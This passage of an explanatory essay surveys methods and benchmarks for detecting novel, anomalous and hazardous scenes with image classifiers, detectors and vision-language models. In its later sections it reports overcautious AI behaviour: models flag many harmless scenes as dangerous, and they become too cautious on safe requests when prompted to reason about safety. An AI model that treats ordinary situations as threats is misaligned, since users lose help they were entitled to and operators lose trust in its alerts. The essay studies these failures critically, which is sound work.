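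Distance scores use features, the list of numbers with which a classifier summarises an image just before it produces raw scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far this list lies from the average list for the nearest known label, and gives more weight to differences that are rare among familiar images. It can miss new objects because training only rewards features that help to tell the known labels apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier had never been trained to tell a dog from a cat.

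Li and colleagues conclude that confidence and distance are the wrong things to measure. A model can assign low confidence to a familiar picture that contains two objects, and high confidence to a novel one. They tested 14 models that sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on the model's output, including energy, also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average. Larger models trained on more data did better, but the improvement was slow.

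The newest family of methods compares the image with words. Some vision-language models place pictures and phrases in a shared space, where a picture lies close to a phrase that describes it. The simplest score converts the picture's closeness to each known label into a probability and takes the highest, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel did. NegLabel adds a pool of words for other things and flags an image if too much of its similarity is to those words. It picks words far in meaning from every known label, so if the known labels include "person" and "tree", the pool is unlikely to contain "man dressed as a tree".

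These scores work well when the novel images are very different from the familiar ones. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a method of this kind let through 18% of pictures of textures but 61% of those in NINCO, a collection closer to ImageNet. Results also vary among collections that are less like ImageNet. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel let through 1% of one collection of nature photographs and 40% of textures.

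The hardest recent test uses mislabelled images from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) checked 2,597 test images that an earlier review had failed to match to any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They found 655 that clearly showed something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of model and novelty score they tried failed to flag at least 51% of these images as new. The images had already fooled human labellers, so they are harder than most new things a camera will record. But they are a fair stand-in for disguises, which people also choose because they resemble something familiar.

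A buyer can't just pick the score that did best in someone else's test, because results depend on the model and the images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested the same simple text score on several vision-language models. When handwritten digits were familiar and textures were novel, the score let through 32% of the novel images on CLIP and 94% on SigLIP 2. When 200 ImageNet categories were familiar and NINCO was novel, the order reversed, with 53% for CLIP and 30% for SigLIP 2. CLIP also struggled with specialised images in an almond-sorting task in *ICONIC-444* (2026), where it named only 20% of the familiar images correctly and novelty scores built on it generally did worse than specialised ones. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) combined text comparison with feature distance for medical images. On tissue samples that differed only moderately from the familiar ones,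 the combination reached an AUC of 0.875 with one model, but distance alone did better with another.

### When there is no box to score

A classifier labels every image, so there is always an output for these scores to evaluate. A detector reports only the boxes whose confidence reaches the threshold, and developers normally attach the novelty score to those boxes. If the man in the tree costume gets no box, he gets no novelty score, and the output looks the same as it would for an empty street.

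*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by taking a detector trained on driving scenes and running it on everyday pictures that researchers commonly use as novel images. In one set, the detector drew no boxes in 59% of the pictures. The usual measures of novelty detection leave such pictures out, so a published AUC for that set covered only the other 41%. A detector could miss every camel in a collection and still get a good result, as long as the score correctly flagged the few boxes it did draw.

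The researchers therefore also counted how many unknown objects each system found. Objects similar to the known kinds, such as a fox for a detector that knows dogs, were easier to find but more often got a wrong label. Very different objects rarely got a wrong label because the detectors often drew no box around them. A developer can instead train a detector with an extra "unknown" label or score the whole picture. However, one distant figure may change the score for the whole picture very little.

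### A limit on every method

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method of detecting novelty can work everywhere. They considered a training procedure that is given only familiar examples and chooses a rule from a fixed set. Detection is learnable if, with enough examples, the procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best result any rule in the set could achieve. It must do this in every situation within a stated range, whatever the novel images are.

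If the range covers all possible situations, detection isn't learnable for any set of rules that offers more than one way to divide familiar from novel. The problem arises when the same image could be either, as with the marines' box. The best verdict then depends on how common hidden marines are, which a system can't learn from any number of pictures of empty boxes.

A further theorem assumes that no image can be both familiar and novel, and still rules out learning under three conditions:

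- For every image, at least one of the available rules would flag it.
- The rules have limited complexity in a technical sense, as those of a neural network of fixed size normally do.
- There is no upper limit to the number of images a rule can accept as familiar.

Roughly, any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and a system can't learn from them which gaps contain unseen images of a familiar kind and which contain something new.

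Detection becomes learnable in narrower cases, such as when the number of possible images is finite and the network is large enough. Digital pictures of a given size are finite in number, but there are far too many for this to help much in practice. Detection is also learnable, given a suitable set of rules, when there is a minimum distance between everything novel and everything familiar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They proved that detection is learnable with such a distance, or without it if familiar and novel images don't overlap and the probabilities of one or the other vary smoothly. In general, though, nobody can say in advance how many examples it will take.

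The theorems rule out a guarantee against every kind of novelty, but they don't imply that a particular camera will miss a particular intruder. The cases with a minimum distance are of little use against someone in disguise, who is trying to look like something familiar.

### Familiar parts, misleading whole

A scene can mislead a system without containing anything new. Tesla's driver-assistance system has disengaged because of a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and Tesla cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls these cases semantic anomalies, in which every part is familiar but the combination causes an error. A detector can correctly identify the traffic lights on the truck while the system wrongly treats them as signals for the road. Scoring each detected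 object for novelty is unlikely to catch this error, because the lights themselves are familiar.

The researchers recreated such scenes in a driving simulator and added oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, software turned the camera's view into a written list of objects, and text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model, judged whether anything on the list might confuse the car. This monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies. A score based on the detector's uncertainty caught 30%, and one based on feature distance caught 48%.

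The 92% is less impressive than it looks because a single alert while an anomaly was in view counted as a success, and the monitor also raised alerts in 22% of the checks when nothing was wrong. If an anomaly stayed in view for five checks, a monitor that raised alerts at random at that rate would catch it 71% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a second run, in which the language model received correct descriptions of the scene. The model caught all 50 anomalies and raised false alarms in only 8% of checks, so most of its earlier errors came from the descriptions.

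A car would need both kinds of monitor, because on ordinary drives the older uncertainty score caught 80% of the detector's own mistakes, while the language model caught 9%. Both raised many false alarms.

Newer models that process the image directly can still get these scenes wrong. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, classified one truck with a traffic light as normal. It flagged another, but because of the truck's bad alignment on the road rather than the traffic light. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often the model makes such errors. *OODBench* (2026) tested unfamiliar images more generally and found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% on familiar images to 59% on the harder of two unfamiliar sets.

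### New and dangerous

In an invented example, a school camera has a perfect novelty score. Over a term it records 1,000 sights unlike anything in its training data, one of which is dangerous. Two other dangerous people walk in looking like ordinary visitors. The system raises 1,000 alerts, of which one is useful, and misses two of the three threats. Improving the score could not change this result, because it already separates new sights from familiar ones perfectly.

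Most novelties are probably harmless, because a scene can be unusual in many ways and few of them involve anyone with the means and intent to hurt somebody. Novelty also depends on what was in the training data. If the school changes its uniform, every pupil may count as new the next morning, although nobody has become more dangerous.

Threats often look ordinary. A knife under a coat doesn't show, and someone planning an attack has good reason to dress and walk like everybody else. Even a visible weapon may not be new to the system. If a model's training pictures included thousands of pistols, a good novelty score should not flag a pistol in good light. A gun detector should catch it instead. Novelty alerts can still give a guard a reason to go and look, as long as they are rare enough that the guard keeps checking them.

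A general-purpose model could in principle judge novelty and danger separately. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on this with 610 computer-generated images. Each image was safe, anomalous, hazardous, or both anomalous and hazardous. The models had to judge independently whether normal interaction with anything in the scene could cause immediate harm and whether anything clearly broke expectations for the place. The researchers balanced the four classes for the test and tried three kinds of prompt: instructions only, instructions with four worked examples, and a prompt that led the model through the decision in steps.

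The table shows how three of the models did on hazards. The first figure in each cell is precision and the second is recall.

| Model | Instructions only | Four examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 0.69 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.96 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.99 |

When prompted to work step by step, Ministral 14B missed almost no hazards, but 40% of its warnings were wrong. When given examples instead, all three models were more precise but missed more hazards.

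The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.85 for hazards and 0.74 for anomalies. With balanced classes, a model that answered "yes" to every image would score 0.67, so the best anomaly score was only a little higher. Gemini 3 Flash, given four examples, had the lowest error rate when both decisions were counted together, at 23%. Replacing the image with a detailed written description generally didn't help.

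The researchers conclude that the models often mistake the unusual for the dangerous. Their overall figures don't prove this, though they are consistent with it, because they don't separate false hazard warnings about odd scenes from those about ordinary ones. The images were also artificial, a few non-experts labelled them, and the researchers dropped any image without an agreed label. The human labellers, too, disagreed more about anomalies than about hazards, so some of the models' errors may arise because the category "anomaly" is vague.

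In a further test on 200 images from an earlier study, the prompt that asked about hazards and anomalies separately produced more accurate "safe" or "dangerous" verdicts than that study's two-way prompt. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the separation may not explain the whole improvement. Nor did it prevent every error, as the system mistook ketchup on a person for blood in one image.

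## Why is the same sight harmless in one place and dangerous in another?

A woman running on an athletics track is an ordinary sight, but if she runs the same way down the middle of a highway, she is in danger. A model's training on everyday pictures includes many runners and many highways. Researchers call the second scene a contextual anomaly, meaning something ordinary in itself that is abnormal in its surroundings. The semantic anomalies that confuse driving systems, such as traffic lights on a truck, are similar. To judge the runner correctly in both places, a system has to consider her together with her surroundings, and it needs some knowledge of what normally happens there.

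### Two scenes at one point

*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) proves that a detector can't judge the same sight normal in one scene and anomalous in another if its first stage discards the difference between the two scenes. In this first stage, an encoder φ turns an image into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. In the second, a decision rule ψ uses only that point to return 0 for "normal" or 1 for "anomalous". The whole detector is *f(x)* = ψ(φ(*x*)).

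Let *x* be the runner on the track, for which the right answer is 0, and *x′* the runner on the highway, for which it is 1. Suppose the encoder puts both images at the same point *z*. Then

$$f(x)=\psi(\phi(x))=\psi(z)=\psi(\phi(x'))=f(x')$$

To be right about both scenes, the detector would have to return 0 for the first and 1 for the second. But it returns ψ(*z*) for both, and ψ(*z*) is a single number. The rule has only two options:

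| Answer at point *z* | Runner on the track | Runner on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | correct | miss |
| Anomalous | false alarm | correct |

A larger or more complex decision rule doesn't help, because the information that would distinguish the two scenes is already gone. Adjusting the threshold on a score doesn't help either, since both scenes get the same score. On a test made up entirely of such pairs, the detector would have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

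The proof depends on the assumption that the two scenes land on exactly the same point. Identical images always do, as with the marines' box, but the runner's two pictures differ in most of their pixels, so we have to check whether each encoder erases the difference. Mishra and colleagues argue that CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in a shared space, nearly erases it because its training favours the subject of a picture over the surroundings. As evidence, they plot CLIP's points for 1,026 photographs in two dimensions, where the normal and anomalous ones overlap. But a fine enough rule can still separate points that are close but not identical.

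The proof doesn't support the researchers' further conclusion that a detector must represent the subject and its surroundings separately. A single list of numbers is enough as long as it differs between the two scenes, and their own detector eventually combines several lists into one. The proof also doesn't show that large vision-language models lose the difference between such scenes. These models usually keep separate numbers for each patch of the image, so they are more likely to retain information about the road as well as the runner.

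### Runners, sofas and shopping carts

Their detector, CC-CLIP, leaves CLIP's own numbers unchanged and adds small trainable parts. The image goes through three versions of the encoder. Training pulls the first version's output towards a description of the subject, the second's towards one of the surroundings, and the third's towards one of the whole scene. A penalty stops the three outputs from becoming alike. The system then combines them, using weights that depend on the image, and compares the result with two phrases in the shared space. One phrase stands for the subject in a normal setting and the other for the subject in an abnormal one. The anomaly score is higher when the result is closer to the abnormal phrase relative to the normal one.

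To train it, the researchers generated 23,000 images in 15 categories, such as a person running, a parked car, a fire and a sofa, each in fitting and unfitting places. They inspected every image by hand and threw away about a fifth of what the generator produced. They then tested the system on the 1,026 real photographs, 479 of which were anomalous.

CC-CLIP reached an AUC of 80.2 out of 100. The best earlier CLIP-based detector, retrained on the same synthetic images, reached 61.5, and plain CLIP reached only 41.2. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model with no training on the task, reached 73.1 by rating each scene's normality from 0 to 10. That is a strong result without task training, and much larger models exist. But being a small model with general training doesn't guarantee such a score. InternVL-1B, which is even smaller, scored 44.5, or 52.2 when the researchers asked how typical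 the scene was.

Plain CLIP's failure only weakly supports the proof that Mishra and colleagues say it confirms. If CLIP had put normal and anomalous scenes at the same points, its AUC would have been about 50. It was 41.2, which is too far below 50 to be chance with this many photographs. CLIP's points therefore held some information about the right answer, but the scoring method used it the wrong way round.

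The tests of CC-CLIP's parts are better evidence that context matters. The AUC was 58.9 with only the version trained on the surroundings and 63.2 with only the one trained on the subject. A detector that had just learned to flag highways as abnormal should have done well on surroundings alone. The researchers had tried to prevent a detector from learning this by giving each category several normal and several abnormal settings.

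None of this measures danger. A sofa in the wrong place rarely hurts anyone, yet CC-CLIP did far better on sofas (94.8) and shopping carts (96.2) than on playing children (73.8) or people running, its worst category at 70.5. The phrases that define its abnormal setting include both "unusual place" and "unsafe context", so the score doesn't separate the two. It also flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, a common way to camp, apparently because nothing like it appeared in training. Training on 15 categories of picture teaches a system little about the thousands of other things people do. Someone has to supply the rest, and for decades that looked nearly impossible.

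### Which facts matter?

In *Programs with Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1960) proposed the advice taker, a program that would hold everyday knowledge as sentences in formal logic. He defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has sixteen premises, including that the car is at home, that one can walk around the home and that one can drive within the county. It should deduce that the man must walk to the car and then drive.

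McCarthy knew that deduction was the easier part, and he expected the program's intelligence, if it had any, to lie in the procedures that choose which premises to use. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked him on this point in the printed discussion of the paper. He asked how a machine would pick out the facts it needed, even if it somehow had countless millions of them in its memory. In McCarthy's example, a taxi might be cheaper, the flight might leave in ten minutes, or the man might cancel his trip. Bar-Hillel didn't believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. McCarthy replied that his simple example already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved them, adding complexity would be easy.

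One difficulty for AI was the frame problem, a technical puzzle about how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Researchers have largely solved that puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, but philosophers found a wider problem behind it, which is how to tell which facts are relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If it is making tea, it needs to register that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to register the patch of shelf that the cup was covering. The robot has to recognise the context before it can pick out the relevant facts.

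The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this defeated the whole approach. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million stored facts to be enough. Minsky proposed organising them into "frames", each describing a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and the facts that normally matter in it. Dreyfus objected that a program would need a second frame to recognise which situation it was in, a third to recognise when to use the second, and so on without end.

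A safety system that relies on frames would have trouble judging a runner on a highway. Its highway frame could include the facts that cars travel fast there and that people on foot are in danger. On the day of a marathon, the road is closed and the system needs the marathon frame instead. To switch, it must already have identified the barriers and the missing traffic as relevant, which is the kind of guidance the frame was supposed to provide.

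Dreyfus was criticizing attempts to write knowledge out as facts and rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that common sense may be closer to a skill. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn typical cases and how to respond to them, without any theory that could be written down. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought this made learning machines loosely modelled on the brain plausible again.

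### What large models already know

Today's language models developed from those machines. They learned that people don't run on highways from news reports, stories and road-safety leaflets, so nobody had to write that fact down for them. Everything in the request affects their computation at once, instead of the model searching a list for the relevant entries. A mention of a marathon can therefore change the answer even though nobody wrote a rule about marathons.

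Leng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning*, give some evidence that video models already have such knowledge. They used an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to find anomalies in XD-Violence, a collection of violent and ordinary clips from films and real life. Its average precision was 59.9 out of 100. This rose to 68.5 when they added hand-written rules for judging anomalies to the prompt, and to 73.2 with rules that another model had distilled from labelled examples. The model itself didn't change, and a page of rules can't teach a model what a fight or an explosion looks like, so it must already have been able to recognise much of that. The researchers conclude that it mainly lacked a criterion for what to count as an anomaly. The distilled rules may also reflect the habits of the people who labelled this collection,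 which would help less elsewhere.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested whether models could tell which facts were relevant to a task. The models had to guide a visitor to a library and decide which of ten facts about the city mattered. The facts included mimosas in flower, free ice cream at a shopping mall and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. Then the path near a café closed, and the visitor also wanted to catch a train to a museum. Several commercial models scored consistently well over five attempts, while the small open models' results varied. But the test used a single scenario, and Oka had already narrowed the world to ten facts. Dreyfus criticized the programs of the 1960s for the same narrowing, because they worked in toy worlds where the programmer had decided beforehand what could be relevant.

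A model can also fail to use a fact it has learned. *ProRAC* (2025) sorted the mistakes language models made when reasoning about sequences of actions. The common mistakes resembled the old problems, such as losing track of what an action leaves unchanged, overlooking its indirect effects, and failing to check all the conditions it requires. So language models can supply much of the knowledge needed, but they still don't apply it reliably. Two methods from 2026 try to improve this for video, without further training, by changing what the model has to consider before it gives a verdict.

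### Judging place, objects and time separately

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*, start from the worry that a model asked about a whole video at once will overlook things. Their system, CSI-VAD, asks three separate questions:

- **Environment.** A vision-language model looks at the first, middle and last frames and describes the place, the time of day and what usually happens there. It then judges frames from the whole video with this description in hand.
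- **Objects.** A detector finds people and things, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. The system draws a box around each one, with its own colour, and the model judges the marked frames.
- **Time.** The model writes a caption for each of a series of frames. The system cuts the series where the meaning of the captions shifts, and a language model summarises each piece and judges the sequence from text alone.

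Each branch gives a yes-or-no verdict, a score between 0 and 1 and a short explanation. The system can combine the scores by taking the highest or the average, or with a formula called noisy-OR:

$$s=1-(1-s_{\text{env}})(1-s_{\text{obj}})(1-s_{\text{time}})$$

If the environment branch gives 0.2, the object branch 0.7 and the time branch 0.1, the average is 0.33 and noisy-OR gives 0.78. One high branch score is enough to make the noisy-OR result high, while averaging dilutes it.

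Separate checks could miss the danger of a person running on a highway. A highway is normal, a person running is normal, and a steady run contains no sudden event, so three branches that each received only one of these would all classify the scene as normal. CSI-VAD partly avoids this because its environment branch receives the frames as well as the description, and its object branch keeps the background behind its boxes.

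Kim and colleagues tested it on UCF-Crime, which contains real surveillance videos, and UBnormal, which contains computer-generated scenes. On UCF-Crime, the same vision-language model had an AUC of 88.4 when asked about the whole video and 92.9 with the three branches and averaging. In one clip, a car park at night suddenly brightened. The model raised a false alarm when asked directly, but the environment branch recognised an ordinary car park with cars coming and going. In another clip, the object branch detected a theft by focusing on a customer's hands at a shelf, which the model had missed when asked directly.

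With fewer frames and a rule that any one branch can raise the alarm, recall on UCF-Crime rose from 0.51 to 0.69 and precision fell from 1.00 to 0.93. The system recognised 10 of 13 burglaries, compared with 3 using the direct question. This gain is encouraging because burglary depends heavily on context, since a burglar and a resident may open the same door, but it comes from very few videos. On UBnormal, recall rose only from 0.20 to 0.30.

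The precision of 0.93 makes false alarms easy to underestimate, because about half of the test videos show a crime or an accident, and real cameras record a far smaller share. Here it means roughly 7 false alarms in 150 normal videos. At that rate, a site that recorded 1,000 harmless clips a day would get nearly 50 false alarms a day.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from context. On UCF-Crime, no branch had a recall above 0.55 on its own, so nearly all of the gain came from combining them. The three branches may catch different things, as the researchers argue, but asking any fallible model three times and combining the answers can also help. Comparing the method with asking three direct questions would separate the two explanations. The method also needs several model calls, a detector and a tracker. It gives only one verdict per video and misses any event that falls between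 the frames it samples.

### Setting a harmless reading against a dangerous one

Many harmless scenes look dangerous. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* that a richer description of danger doesn't help a model recognize these scenes as harmless, because a stage fight also matches a good description of a fight. Their method, contrastive event adjudication, makes the model weigh each dangerous interpretation of a scene against a harmless one that would look much the same.

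They wrote a fixed list of eight kinds of hazard, including violence, vehicle accidents, fire, theft, crowd panic and medical emergencies. Each has three descriptions of the danger and three of its harmless lookalikes. For violence, the lookalikes include contact sports, martial arts training and stage performance, and for fire they include fog, steam and fireworks. Two more descriptions cover ordinary activity in general. The list also includes the visible evidence that would show each hazard is beginning, continuing or ending.

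The method cuts a video into two-second intervals and takes one frame per second. A CLIP-type model first measures how well the interval matches every description, and computes a margin for each hazard:

$$m=E_{\text{danger}}-\max(E_{\text{ordinary}},\,E_{\text{lookalike}})$$

Suppose two men are grappling, and the match scores are 0.27 for violence, 0.21 for ordinary activity and 0.25 for lookalikes such as martial arts. The margin for violence is 0.02. It would have been 0.06 against ordinary activity alone, so most of the apparent danger disappears when the method also compares the scene with the lookalikes.

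The margin is only a proposal, which a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks. The model receives all eight pairs of readings with their margins, along with frames from the interval and from the two seconds before and after it. Its instructions are to accept a danger only if the event is visible in the interval itself and the harmless readings don't explain it adequately. The surrounding frames show what is normal there, but a danger that appears only in them doesn't count. The final score is the probability the model gives the word "abnormal" as against "normal".

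The table compares each method's AUC with that of the same vision-language model asked directly. The two methods' results aren't comparable with each other, because CSI-VAD scores a whole video and contrastive event adjudication scores every frame.

| Method | Test collection | Asked directly | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI-VAD (256 frames, averaged) | UCF-Crime | 88.4 | 92.9 |
| CSI-VAD (256 frames, averaged) | UBnormal | 58.7 | 71.6 |
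| Contrastive event adjudication | UCF-Crime | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Contrastive event adjudication | UBnormal | 70.4 | 77.6 |

Yin and colleagues also ran a test closer to the runner's problem, using 75 pairs of intervals from UBnormal. Each pair had one abnormal and one normal interval that the first stage had scored as almost equally suggestive of the same hazard. When asked directly, the model gave the abnormal interval the higher score in 65% of pairs, and the full method did so in 80%. The method lowered the scores of normal intervals that looked dangerous by 11.5 percentage points on average and barely changed the scores of the abnormal ones, as weighing a harmless explanation should. The same comparison gave a smaller gain on UCF-Crime, and on XD-Violence the gain was too small to rule out chance.

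One of the paper's own checks complicates this explanation. The full method multiplies the positive margins by a large factor when the eight hazards taken together look likely. Without this step, the vision-language model still received every pair of readings and all the surrounding frames, but the AUC on UCF-Crime was 80.9, almost the same as for the direct question. On UBnormal, about half of the gain remained. Pairing a harmless reading with a dangerous one therefore wasn't enough for real surveillance video, and much of the benefit depended on amplifying the numbers from the first stage. The exact wording of the readings mattered less, since two complete rewrites of the list lowered the main measures by at most 1.7 points.

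The method calls an 8-billion-parameter model once for every two seconds of video, or 43,200 times a day for one camera. It can't judge each two-second segment until the next one has ended. It samples only one frame per second, so it can miss a brief event. It also doesn't use sound, and its list of eight hazards won't cover every workplace.

Both methods also take all their context from the video. One of the eight hazards is entry to a restricted area, and its harmless counterpart is an authorised worker, guard or resident in the same place. If a man in plain clothes climbs onto a school roof, the frames may not show whether he has permission. A vision-language model could read the day's list of contractors along with the pictures, but someone at the school would have to provide the list and keep it up to date.

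## Do general-purpose models judge the situation or the look of danger?

General-purpose models can tell violent video from ordinary video very well. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) ran several systems on 799 clips from XD-Violence, the collection that Yin and colleagues also used. Each system had to decide whether a clip showed violence or danger that a security operator should look at. The researchers didn't train any of the models for the task.

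They scored the decisions with F1, whose formula is:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is close to 1 only when precision and recall are both close to 1. Of the 799 clips, 499 are violent, so a system that flagged every clip would have an F1 of 0.77.

A single model from Alibaba's Qwen team that takes in both picture and sound scored 0.968, and a pipeline of separate programs scored 0.967. The programs in the pipeline describe the video every four seconds, detect objects, tag sounds and transcribe speech. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, then reads all their observations in one chronological list and gives a verdict.

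Reading the whole list seems to help because it puts each observation in context. When the language model instead searched the observations with tools, F1 fell to 0.935. That version raised 13 false alarms that the full-list version avoided, eight of them because it relied on false detections of objects such as pistols. In the full list, nearby descriptions made such detections implausible. The pipeline's decisions also depended on the evidence it cited. When the researchers hid the cited observations, 49% of decisions changed, compared with 0.6% when they hid the same number of other observations at random.

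The labels in XD-Violence mark violence, which isn't quite what an operator needs to know, so two people watched 120 of the clips without seeing the labels and judged whether an operator would need to look. They also marked when each incident happened and whether they had relied on sight, sound or speech. Of the clips each could decide, one annotator, who was also one of the researchers, agreed with the labels on 97.9%, and the other agreed on all of them. The first annotator thought an operator would need to look at a clip of motorcyclists closing in on a car, which the collection labels as normal. Neither could decide about a clip of a dead whale that burst while somebody was cutting it open, which counts as an explosion but endangered nobody.

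The two annotators relied on sound or speech in 85.5% and 93.9% of the violent clips that had any. Adding sound to the pipeline raised F1 by only 0.012. There was little room for a larger gain, and the sound tagger was weak on fights and abuse. Where the annotators had relied on sound, the tagger picked up a relevant noise in 76% of the shootings but only 25% of the fights and 11% of the scenes of abuse.

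Mokhtari and colleagues also warn about automatic video descriptions. They first told the describing model to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw any. It then ended 91% of its descriptions by denying that such things were visible, sometimes right after describing a gun. With neutral wording, only 6% of the descriptions contained a denial, and the scores above come from this corrected version. Such descriptions need checking before they are passed to a second model, because asking a model to look for weapons can itself make it deny seeing any.

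The high scores come from easy clips. Most of the clips the annotators saw were clear-cut, and the collection comes largely from films and online videos rather than security cameras. Film directors want the audience to recognise a fight at once. In such clips, danger and the look of danger nearly always appear together, so a model could score 0.968 by reacting to either.

### The same question in two places

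Matched pairs can separate danger from its appearance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced MSSBench in *Multimodal Situational Safety*. It pairs the same request with two different pictures. In one example, a user asks how to practise running, and the picture shows either a clean walkway or the edge of a cliff. Because the words are identical, the model can tell only from the picture that it should give a warning.

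MSSBench has 1,960 pairs, each with a picture and a request, and half of them are safe. The requests are questions to a chat assistant in 1,200 pairs and instructions to a household robot in the other 760, such as to use a microwave that has a knife inside. About a third of the pairs concern physical harm. The rest involve damage to property, illegal acts or offensive behaviour, so a score on MSSBench measures more than whether a model recognises danger.

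The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded correctly to 94.8% of the safe chat cases but only 43.5% of the unsafe ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 34.3% of the unsafe ones right and GPT-4o 19.8%. On the robot instructions, even Claude recognised only 13.4% of the unsafe cases. The models had to warn of danger while answering an ordinary question, without being told to look for it. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to reason explicitly about safety, the models did better on average but became too cautious in safe situations.

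These models are long out of date, but models still make many errors in newer tests of the same kind. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) adds sound. Each of its 1,196 scenarios combines a generated picture, a generated sound clip and a spoken remark given as text. Every unsafe scenario has a safe partner that differs in only one or two conditions. The researchers mostly tested small open models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniVinci and Gemma 4 12B, along with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

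Gemini classified 64.4% of the scenarios correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on physical harm, where it got 79% of the safe scenarios and 81% of the unsafe ones right. It labeled about four in ten of the safe property damage scenarios unsafe, although Luong and colleagues say that models handle this category well too. It did worse on social harm, such as exclusion or exploitation, where it missed more than half of the unsafe scenarios. It also labeled two-thirds of the safe crime scenarios unsafe.

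The researchers found that models often focus on one worrying detail and ignore evidence that explains it. In one safe scenario, a driver's phone showed a text notification, and the models concluded that the driver was using the phone. The researchers had given them a correct written description of the situation, so a poor view of the scene can't explain the mistake.

### Harmless scenes that look like emergencies

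In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul answered calls about flames that turned out to be fireplace videos on television screens. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested whether vision-language models make similar mistakes. They used GPT-4o to generate 100 pairs of pictures, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a class practising on a mannequin. They kept revising each pair until three evaluators agreed that one picture clearly showed an emergency and the other was clearly safe.

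They asked 17 models whether each scene was dangerous or safe. The table shows six of them. The false-alarm figures come from the supplement to the conference version, *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2026).

| Model | Emergencies recognised, out of 100 | False alarms in 100 safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 54 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 66 |
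| InternVL3 8B | 80 | 31 |
| Phi-3.5-vision 4B | 70 | 43 |

The main paper reports lower false-alarm rates for the three commercial models, between 38% and 42%, but those figures are inconsistent with the precision and recall in its table. Either way, the models judged many harmless scenes to be dangerous. LLaVA-Next 7B warned that a magician might cut himself on the playing card in his mouth, and that a man harvesting carrots might be buried by collapsing soil. All 17 models misjudged seven of the safe pictures, including a storm on a drive-in cinema screen and a flood on a poster.

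A smaller test with 25 pairs of real photographs gave similar results. Claude 4 Sonnet recognised every emergency, but only 57% of its warnings were correct. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to models misjudging things they had recognised. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* also reports many pairs that models saw correctly but misjudged.

The researchers then told four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. False alarms fell, but the models missed more emergencies. The researchers also tried different thresholds on the scores of three open models. At the threshold that gave InternVL3 8B its highest F1, its precision was 0.78 and its recall 0.63. With 100 emergencies and 100 safe scenes, that means about 18 false alarms and 37 misses. These figures seem to contradict the researchers' conclusion that false alarms dominate even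 at the best threshold. A different threshold can turn overreaction into underreaction, but it can't improve how well the model ranks emergencies above safe scenes, which the AUC put at only about 0.73.

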